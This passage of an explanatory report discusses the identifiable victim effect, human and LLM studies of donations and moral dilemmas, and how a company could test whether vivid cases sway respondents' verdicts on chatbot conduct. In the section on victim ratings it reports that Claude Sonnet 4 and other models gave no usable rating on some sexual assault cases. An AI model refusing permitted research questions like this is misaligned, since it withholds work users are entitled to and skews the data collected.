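Another of Raiyan's experiments added details about a sick child one at a time. Stating that the child was seven raised gifts by 38 cents, the largest single increase. Gifts then fell to an average of $3.27 as the description added that she was a girl, that her name was Rokia and that she came from Bamako in Mali. They rose to $3.62 when the models read a full story, which described her braids and how she used to help her mother carry water.

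The name therefore did little to raise donations, so a company that uses a model to judge cases could not make it neutral just by deleting names. But the full story also said that Rokia weighed only 28 pounds, far below a healthy weight for her age. The models may have given more because she seemed more ill, which is a better reason to give more than a detail like her braids.

Models did not show the singularity effect that Kogut and Ritov found in people. When the prompt gave no details, models offered $3.33 for one child and $3.13 for eight. With full stories they offered $3.59 for either, so identification raised gifts to the group slightly more than gifts to the individual. The models were also insensitive to scope, since they offered no more for eight children than for one.

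Average gifts fell from $3.29 for one hungry child to $2.38 for three million. In the prompt, the single child had a name and an age, while the larger groups were anonymous, so part of the drop may come from losing the identified child rather than from compassion fade.

A victim's origin mattered less than whether the prompt identified a victim at all. Models gave $4.08 to a named girl from the United States and $3.80 to one from Mali, compared with $2.88 and $2.80 when they read statistics about children in each region. Most of the difference between the two girls came from one model, GPT-OSS-20B, which gave $4.53 to the American and $2.76 to the Malian. Changing a child's name to vary the wording could therefore change that model's answer. *FairFund-Bench* (2026), a test of bias in how models allocate aid, deals with this problem by using names associated with each race and gender equally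 often for every cause of need. A company could balance its own cases the same way.

### Asking a model to reason first

Small and colleagues found that calculation lowered people's gifts to Rokia, so one might expect a model that reasons before answering to favour her less. Raiyan tested this by adding different instructions to the prompt:

| Instruction | Named child | Statistics | d |
|---|---|---|---|
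| None | $3.00 | $2.83 | 0.15 |
| Think step by step | $3.26 | $2.84 | 0.41 |
| Think about the victims' feelings | $3.51 | $3.22 | 0.28 |
| Think about lives saved per dollar | $3.15 | $3.23 | −0.05 |

General step-by-step reasoning almost tripled the effect. Raiyan attributes this to models starting with a sympathetic reason and then writing others that agree with it, but the study did not analyse the models' reasoning to check. Another possible explanation is that the instruction was to consider the impact of the donation, and only the appeal for the named child explained what the money would do. The answer format also put the donation before the explanation, so some models may have chosen an amount before writing their reasons.

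The utilitarian instruction, which focused on lives saved per dollar, removed the effect mainly by raising gifts to the millions of unnamed victims, whereas the lesson that Small and colleagues gave people had lowered gifts to Rokia. The instruction works by specifying which moral standard the model should use, so a company that added it would get more consistent answers but would be deciding in advance a question it meant to ask the public.

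Telling models about the bias did not remove it. They could nearly always define the identifiable victim effect when asked, but after reading the lesson about Jessica McClure, they gave the named child as much as before and the millions 18 cents less, which widened the gap from 36 to 54 cents. In another experiment, the prompt described the preference as irrational and instructed models to be consistent, but they still favoured the named child (d = 0.27).

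### Vivid suffering and verdicts on conduct

How a model gives away imaginary money is only indirect evidence of how it would judge a chatbot's behaviour. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested moral judgment more directly by giving 22 models dilemmas in which they had to choose whether to break a rule, for example by killing a gang leader to save hostages. GPT-4o rewrote the dilemmas, and some versions added vivid descriptions of the suffering that breaking the rule would relieve, such as "terrified screams", without changing the available actions, the number of people or the main outcome.

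This shows that a model can make a plain case vivid when asked, but not how often models add vivid details unasked, which would matter more to a company that only wanted its cases reworded.

In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, the vivid versions raised the average share who would break the rule from about 57% to 67% (the confidence interval for the increase was 4 to 18 percentage points). Each person saw only one version of a dilemma. Most experiments on gruesome wording in mock trials found no such effect, so this is some of the best evidence that wording alone can change judgements of conduct. But Sauter and Schirmer told respondents to answer from their immediate intuitions, and respondents might have given the vivid details less weight after more thought. The researchers also did not test versions with irrelevant extra details, which would have shown how much any added text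 changes verdicts.

Models moved in the same direction, by an average of 4 points for Meta's models and 8 for OpenAI's. Sauter and Schirmer also tested two models with built-in reasoning switched on and off. Unlike the step-by-step instruction in Raiyan's study, built-in reasoning made little difference, changing the effect of vivid suffering by less than one point in each model.

Different cases moved models and people, so a model can be a poor substitute for respondents even when its average shift is similar to theirs. Across the 20 dilemmas, the correlation between the shifts in people's verdicts and in a model's ranged from −0.33 to 0.61, and was 0.11 for GPT-5.1. In a dilemma about banning a controversial user from a social media platform, a mention of "sleepless nights and anxiety" completely reversed some models' choices. In dilemmas about assisted death, descriptions of agony moved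 people but left most models unchanged, perhaps because of the models' safety training. Twenty dilemmas are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, but the results give a company little reason to trust a model to predict which cases would sway its respondents.

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found a related problem in older models. The models' moral ratings matched people's on 30 familiar scenarios, but some models barely changed their ratings when new wording changed the meaning. For example, people rated campaigning for the release of rightly convicted prisoners as much less moral than campaigning for wrongly convicted ones, while the models rated the two about equally. A model can therefore agree with people on the original case and still fail to predict their verdict on a variation, which is what a company would most want it to predict.

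Models may also be a poor guide to how people respond to numbers. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), nine models rated how good or bad it would feel to win or lose various amounts of money. Their ratings grew in proportion to the amount raised to a power between 0.01 and 0.37, whereas people's choices between gambles suggest a power of about 0.88. At a power of 0.37, winning ten times as much feels only 2.3 times as good, compared with 7.6 times at 0.88. Ratings and choices are different measures, and results about money may not carry over to lives. But if the pattern extends to injuries, a model used in place of human respondents would exaggerate the indifference to numbers that worries Slovic.

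### Whether victims seem like better people

A model that summarises a case might also describe the victim too favourably. People tend to judge someone as more moral after learning that the person was wronged. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, tested five models with a story about Lucia, a student who lends her iPad to a classmate. The classmate returns it in one version and breaks it in the other. Lucia acts the same way in both, but the models rated her character 0.5 to 1.9 points higher on a nine-point scale when she was the victim, compared with a human benchmark of 0.5 points.

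Lucia has a name in both versions, so this is not the identifiable victim effect. The study is small, with ten usable answers from each model per version, and the human figure comes from a different story. Still, the result suggests checking whether a model's summary of respondents' reasons presents an injured child's parents as careful and loving when the case did not describe them. Readers of such a summary might blame the chatbot more than respondents did.

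Some models failed to rate cases of more serious harm. When Liu asked about a woman who had been sexually assaulted, Claude Sonnet 4 gave no usable rating in up to 30 attempts, and two other models failed to rate one of the two versions of the case. A company that used such models to judge its cases could lose the most serious ones, which would make severe harms look rarer than they were in the original set.

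### Using models to screen cases

A company might also ask a model to flag the cases that could sway respondents. *BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026) tested a similar ability on news articles. Two trained annotators marked passages in 50 articles that were likely to trigger any of nine biases, and Fettach resolved their disagreements. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, then tried to find the same passages.

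The scores use F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses passages or marks the wrong ones. With ten annotated articles as examples, the models scored between 0.64 and 0.69 at naming the biases an article might trigger, not far below the annotators' 0.75 against each other. The models were much worse at locating the passages responsible, with the best model scoring 0.22 compared with the annotators' 0.50.

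Results for identified victims were worse still. The models averaged about 0.4 at recognising which articles contained such a trigger, and only 0.09 at locating it. A model would score 0.4 if it flagged eight articles and three of them were among the seven that contained one. The scores are imprecise because seven is a small number, but a company that relied on this kind of screening would miss many cases and waste time on false alarms.

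The models also had less guidance than the annotators, whose instructions said that a personal story does not count as a trigger if the article gives statistics alongside it. The models' one-line definition left this out, which may explain some of their errors. The rule would work badly for a company, because a case that described the injured seven-year-old at length could still pass if it mentioned the number of users at risk.

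Screening might work better if the company asked a model simpler questions, such as whether the case names anyone, quotes a victim or describes pain, and whether it does the same for the people harmed by a refusal. Fettach and De Bie found that models often mark a passage as biased because of surface cues, such as a negative word or a mention of an expert, even when it does not meet the definition of the bias. This is a fault when a model is meant to detect manipulation, but the simpler questions are only about surface cues. Fettach and De Bie did not test such questions, and a person would still have to decide which details to remove, since some, such as a child's age, may be relevant to the verdict.

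## Whether comparison and study design remove the effect

A company that distrusts its vivid cases could keep them but show respondents the injured child beside the people a refusal would harm, or ask about one victim before asking about many. Psychologists have tried both approaches on decisions about whom to help, but not on judgements of an AI system's conduct.

### Why comparison should favour numbers

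Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for a dictionary. One had 5,000 entries and was in mint condition, and the other had 10,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one of them offered more for the smaller dictionary, while people who saw both offered more for the larger. Anyone can tell that a torn cover is a fault, but few people know whether 5,000 entries is a lot until they see a dictionary with twice as many.

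*Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested in separate evaluation* (Erlandsson, 2021) explains such reversals with two terms from later work by Li and Hsee. A feature's evaluability is how easily people can judge it without a comparison, and its justifiability is whether people think it should affect the decision. The number of lives saved is hard to judge on its own, but nearly everyone thinks it should count. In one experiment, people who saw only one appeal offered no more to save 200 polar bears than to save 100, but people who saw both offered almost twice as much for the 200.

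A name and a face, by contrast, arouse feeling without any comparison, but most people do not believe they make a person more valuable. The theory therefore predicts that people will favour one identified victim over several unidentified ones in separate evaluation, but will favour the group in joint evaluation.

Kogut and Ritov had already found a reversal of this kind in *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations* (2005). In their first experiment, 153 students who had just earned 20 shekels were asked to donate towards a drug for either one sick child or eight. They gave an average of 10.7 shekels to one identified child and 5.0 to eight identified children. The total cost of the drug was the same in both cases, so a donor who values every life should have preferred to help the eight. No student saw both appeals, so none could notice the inconsistency.

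In a second experiment, the single child again received more than the eight children when students saw only one appeal. Students who evaluated both appeals gave about the same to each, and those who had to choose between them picked the eight more often.

Kogut and Ritov considered a sensible reason for favouring the single child, who might be in more danger because eight families might raise the money together and one family could not. That reason would still apply when students choose between the appeals, so it does not easily explain why the preference reversed. All the children in this comparison had names and faces, so the experiment tested the singularity effect, not the effect of identification.

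### Identified and unidentified patients side by side

Erlandsson tested the effect of identifying patients in two online studies, one about children with cancer (845 people) and one about adults with COVID-19 (1,135 people). Each medical project would treat three identified patients, one identified patient or three unidentified patients, all for the same cost. Some participants saw one project, rated it from 0 to 100 and said what percentage of an imaginary budget it should receive. Others saw two projects side by side, rated both and divided a budget between them. A third group had to choose one of two projects, and could use a random number generator if they had no preference.

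In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the identified patients and the second for the unidentified ones. An asterisk marks a difference that was not statistically significant.

| Patients treated | Task | Child cancer | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 identified or 3 unidentified | Rating, seen alone | 87.3 / 79.5 | 70.1 / 60.2 |
| | Budget, seen alone | 59.1% / 54.7%* | 32.7% / 33.1%* |
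| | Rating, side by side | 89.3 / 84.5 | 77.5 / 72.5 |
| | Budget, side by side | 55.9% / 44.1% | 52.8% / 47.2% |
| | Forced choice | 73% / 27% | 65% / 35% |
| 1 identified or 3 unidentified | Rating, seen alone | 80.1 / 79.5* | 56.2 / 60.2* |
| | Budget, seen alone | 56.6% / 54.7%* | 27.9% / 33.1% |
| | Rating, side by side | 63.4 / 86.8 | 49.2 / 76.8 |
| | Budget, side by side | 31.0% / 69.0% | 28.3% / 71.7% |
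| | Forced choice | 13% / 87% | 13% / 87% |

When the projects would treat the same number of people, comparison reduced the preference for identified patients but did not remove it. The gap in ratings fell from 7.7 points to 4.8 in the cancer study and from 9.9 to 5.0 in the COVID-19 study. Most people who divided a budget between equal groups split it evenly (45 of 64 in the cancer study and 59 of 89 in the COVID-19 study), but the remaining 19 in the cancer study all gave more to the identified patients. A company that allows only two answers could turn a mild preference like this into a clear majority. If 30% of respondents prefer one option and the other 70% choose at random, that option gets about 65% of the vote.

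Only 13% of people chose a project that would treat one identified patient over one that would treat three unidentified patients. Identification therefore worked as what *Beneficiary effects in prosocial decision making* calls a tiebreaker, and did not override a threefold difference in the number of patients treated.

The theory's predictions were less accurate for separate evaluation. It predicted that people would rate one identified patient above three unidentified ones, but the ratings were about equal in both studies. Comparison therefore changed near-indifference into a strong preference for the larger group, rather than reversing a preference for the single patient. People who saw only one project also rated three identified patients well above one, so they were sensitive to the number of patients even without a comparison.

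The higher ratings for a named group of three are also surprising, because Kogut and Ritov expect identification to help only individuals, and Lee and Feeley's average effect for groups was slightly negative. The effect sizes (d) for ratings in separate evaluation, calculated from Erlandsson's figures, were about 0.45 and 0.39, far above the 0.10 that Lee and Feeley found across studies of giving. Yet people who saw one project gave the identified patients no larger share of the budget. Neither ratings nor verdicts on a chatbot commit anyone to spending money, so null results for money may understate how much a name can shift those verdicts.

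Erlandsson used a difference of three patients to one, so the studies do not show how large the difference must be to outweigh identification. People might still choose ten identified patients over eleven unidentified ones. In the chatbot example, comparison should protect the verdict best when one rule causes far more injuries than the other, but in that case a modest extra weight for the child could not have changed the verdict anyway.

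### Appeals in sequence and on a fundraising site

Respondents may not need to see options side by side to compare them. In three online experiments with 1,348 participants, Garinther, Arrow and Razavi (2021), in *Victim Number Effects in Charitable Giving*, showed people several appeals for groups of 1, 2, 5, 7 and 12. Participants donated more to larger groups, whether the appeals came in ascending or random order and whether or not they first saw an overview of all the appeals.

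A study that asks each respondent about a series of cases may therefore produce some of the benefit of comparison by accident. But these appeals differed openly in the number of people who needed help, and a series of cases about drug doses, data sales and legal advice would give respondents no such difference to notice. Meier also reports that an earlier experiment by Västfjäll and colleagues found compassion fade in joint evaluation, so comparison does not always prevent it.

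*The Compassion Fade Effect* (Meier, 2025) looked for the same pattern in nearly 30,000 campaigns on GoFundMe, where visitors can compare campaigns. Each additional person in a campaign's picture was associated with about 1% more donations and $25 more raised, compared with an average total of around $3,500. Donations peaked at six people and then fell. The effect is small, and without a group of donors who saw only one campaign, the data can't show that comparison caused it. Many donors also come through a friend's direct request and never browse other campaigns, although Meier used web traffic and social media shares to allow for this.

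In a working paper, Meier advises someone raising money for a sick child to show the whole family. If that works, comparison can introduce its own distortion by making donors respond to a larger number that may be unrelated to how much good their money does.

### Asking about one person first

Hsee's method of asking about one person before many is called unit asking. Moche and colleagues tested it with an appeal for Christmas presents for 20 kindergarten children from poor families. People offered an average of $47 for the group when they answered only that question, and $90 when they had first said what they would give one child. In another of their studies, the group had either 20 or 200 children:

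| Question order | 20 children | 200 children |
|---|---|---|
| Group only | $39 | $75 |
| One child or five children first, then the group | $63 | $204 |

People were more sensitive to the number of children when they were asked the first question. They then offered about three times as much for 200 children as for 20, whereas without that question the difference was not statistically significant. A donor who valued every child's present equally would have offered ten times as much.

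The choice of unit also mattered. Among people first asked about a smaller unit, those who started with five children then offered an average of $174 for the whole group of 200, while those who started with one offered $93 for the same group. Some people may have used their first answer as an anchor for the second. All the offers were hypothetical and had no upper limit, so a few very large ones affected the averages. The standard deviation of offers for the 200 children after a first question was $931.

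These studies can't show whether unit asking removes the identifiable victim effect on donations, because identifying a child didn't raise donations in any of them. In one study it lowered them. People who read a letter from the parents of a girl who had died of cancer offered $56 to help a hospital's 20 young patients, while people who read about the hospital's work offered $71. The girl could no longer be helped, which may be why her story did not make people more generous.

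Unit asking did remove a difference in feeling. The letter aroused more distress and sympathy than the description of the hospital among people who answered only the question about the group, but not among people who were also thinking about what to give one child. Perhaps these people pictured a single child whichever version they read. If so, unit asking might reduce the gap between a vivid case and a plain one by making the plain case more vivid, so a smaller gap would not mean that feeling had less influence.

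### Whether comparison reveals values

One argument that joint evaluation reveals people's values is that it gives them information they lacked. A person who offers more for the smaller dictionary has not decided that 5,000 entries are better than 10,000, and a donor who gives more to one child than to eight has probably not decided that eight lives matter less. Seeing the alternative lets them apply a standard they already held.

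In joint evaluation, people still override numbers when they think they have a good enough reason, but a name does not seem to be one. Erlandsson also asked people to choose between treating one relative and three strangers, and 70% chose the relative. In the studies of identified patients, which used the same one-to-three ratio, only 13% chose the smaller group. In another choice, 80% preferred treating four patients now to treating six in a year.

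The opposing answer is that joint evaluation changes the question, because showing people two projects that differ in only one respect suggests that this difference should decide the matter. People who saw only one project gave almost the same rating to treating six patients now (73) as to treating six in a year (70). When the projects were shown side by side, the ratings were 81 and 58. Participants may have realised how much they cared about delay, or they may have given it more weight than they otherwise would have because it was the only difference.

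People may also give the answer they find easiest to defend. In Erlandsson's studies, as in the earlier experiment on male and female patients, people treated the sexes equally until they had to choose between them, and then 78% picked the women. Erlandsson suggests that people first try to express a preference they can justify, and use another if they can't answer with a tie. If so, the strong preference for three unidentified patients might partly reflect what people think they should say.

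The contrast between relatives and named strangers makes the first answer more convincing for names and faces than for the other features that distinguish an identified victim. For example, a respondent might favour Ann because her risk is concentrated, and a comparison that shows only the numbers of patients would hide that reason.

The company has to choose a rule for the chatbot that affects both children who might be injured by its wrong answers and families who might go without advice when it refuses. Respondents who see both groups together are closer to making that decision than those who see only the injured child. Ranking answers side by side, as OpenAI's participants did, does not let respondents compare the two groups if they read about only one victim.

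### Comparing two versions of each case

Neither kind of evaluation shows a company whether its own cases sway respondents. To find out, the company could write an identified and a statistical version of every case, show each respondent one of the two at random, and compare the verdicts.

The versions must contain the same facts. In the drug-dose case, both could include the facts that the company expects wrong answers to send two seven-year-olds to hospital among the families of a million users, that one child has already gone, and that refusals would leave some parents without advice at night. The statistical version would describe the injured child only as one of the two, while the identified version would add her name and a few details of her life. The statistical version could include neutral details about the chatbot to keep the lengths equal. Sauter and Schirmer's dilemmas lacked this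 control.

Several smaller choices could spoil the comparison:

- The company should balance the sexes and nationalities that names suggest across cases.
- Respondents should give their verdict before they rate their feelings. In one study by Moche and colleagues, people offered $60 when they rated their feelings first and $46 when they rated them afterwards.
- Each respondent could see some cases in the identified version and others in the statistical one, but a mixture might lead them to guess the purpose. Comparing verdicts on the first case that each person sees would provide a check.

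Random assignment makes the two groups of respondents similar on average, so a reliable difference between their verdicts must come from the wording. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where 1.96 corresponds to the usual threshold for statistical significance and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect. For d = 0.10, this gives about 1,570 people per version. Halving the effect to 0.05 would quadruple the number to about 6,270. A yes-or-no question also needs more people than a rating scale, because it records less about each respondent. If the same shift moved support for refusal from 48% to 52%, the company would need about 2,450 people per version.

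### Why more respondents are not enough

That calculation applies to a single case. A company usually wants to know whether vivid descriptions sway respondents in general, and the answer may differ between cases. In *The influence of identifiability and singularity in moral decision making*, subjects decided how to allocate vaccines. Identifying a single person had a negative effect or none in two of three experiments, while identifying a group had a more consistently positive effect. The study of 2.7 million decisions also found frequent reversals.

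Suppose the true shift averages zero across all the cases a chatbot might face but varies between cases with a standard deviation of 0.3. Naming the victim would raise support for refusal in some cases and lower it in others, and a company that tests nine cases would get a chance mixture of the two. The standard error, which measures how far the estimated average shift typically falls from the truth, is 0.3 divided by the square root of the number of cases, or 0.10 for nine cases and 0.03 for 100.

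The company also has ordinary sampling error, because it asks only some of the people it could ask. With J cases and n people per version of each, the combined standard error is

√(0.3²/J + 2/(nJ))

The second term shrinks as n grows, but the first does not contain n at all. The table shows what this means in practice, counting one verdict per person per case and treating the verdicts as independent:

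| Cases | People per version | Total verdicts | Error from respondents | Error from cases | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1,570 | 28,260 | 0.012 | 0.100 | 0.101 |
| 9 | 15,700 | 282,600 | 0.004 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 100 | 157 | 31,400 | 0.011 | 0.030 | 0.032 |

Increasing the number of respondents tenfold leaves the error for nine cases almost unchanged. Spreading about the original number of verdicts over 100 cases cuts it by two thirds. More respondents make the estimates for those nine cases more precise, but the cases may still be unrepresentative.

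With nine cases, the average shift could easily come out at 0.15 or −0.15 when the true average is zero. If the company accounted only for sampling error among respondents, it would call that result highly significant, and nine other cases might give the opposite answer. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 0.10, the company would need about 71 cases, even with unlimited respondents.

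The figure of 0.3 is an assumption. Lee and Feeley's data on giving, converted to d, suggest a standard deviation of very roughly 0.2, which would reduce the requirement to about 31 cases. Nobody has measured how much verdicts on AI conduct vary, and they could vary more or less than gifts do.

Cases must also differ enough to count separately. Ten versions of the drug-dose case with different medicines will probably share much of the same shift, so they add less information than ten unrelated cases. Feng and colleagues began with 33 seed cases. If those were a random sample of the questions a legal chatbot receives, the error from cases would be about 0.05, and having GPT-4 write hundreds of variations would not reduce it much.

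If the company wants to know only about the nine cases it tested, perhaps because it will write a rule for each, the choice of cases adds no error, and more respondents make the estimates more precise. But the company should report nine separate shifts instead of an average.

A large set of cases can also show how much the shift varies from case to case. With 157 people per version, sampling error alone would give the measured shifts a standard deviation of about 0.11. If the observed standard deviation were 0.32, most of the variation would be real. The company could then look for a pattern, such as whether names matter more when the victim is a child. It should retest with new respondents any cases that stand out, because about five in every 100 would cross the usual threshold for statistical significance by chance even if naming never mattered.

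### Which version to believe

Suppose 52% of respondents in the test want the chatbot to refuse in the identified version and 48% in the statistical one. The difference shows that the description influenced the verdict, but not whether the name made respondents give the injury too much weight or the figures made them give it too little. Random assignment can't determine which, however many cases and people the company adds.

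If respondents could see both versions afterwards and revise their verdicts, the test would take their own reflection into account. But telling them that only the description differs may push them in one direction, as the lesson about the effect may have done to donors.

If a company follows the majority, it has to choose between responses to the version about a child and responses to the version that gives a number only when the majority differs between them. To decide which to trust, it needs either respondents' considered views or a moral standard of its own.
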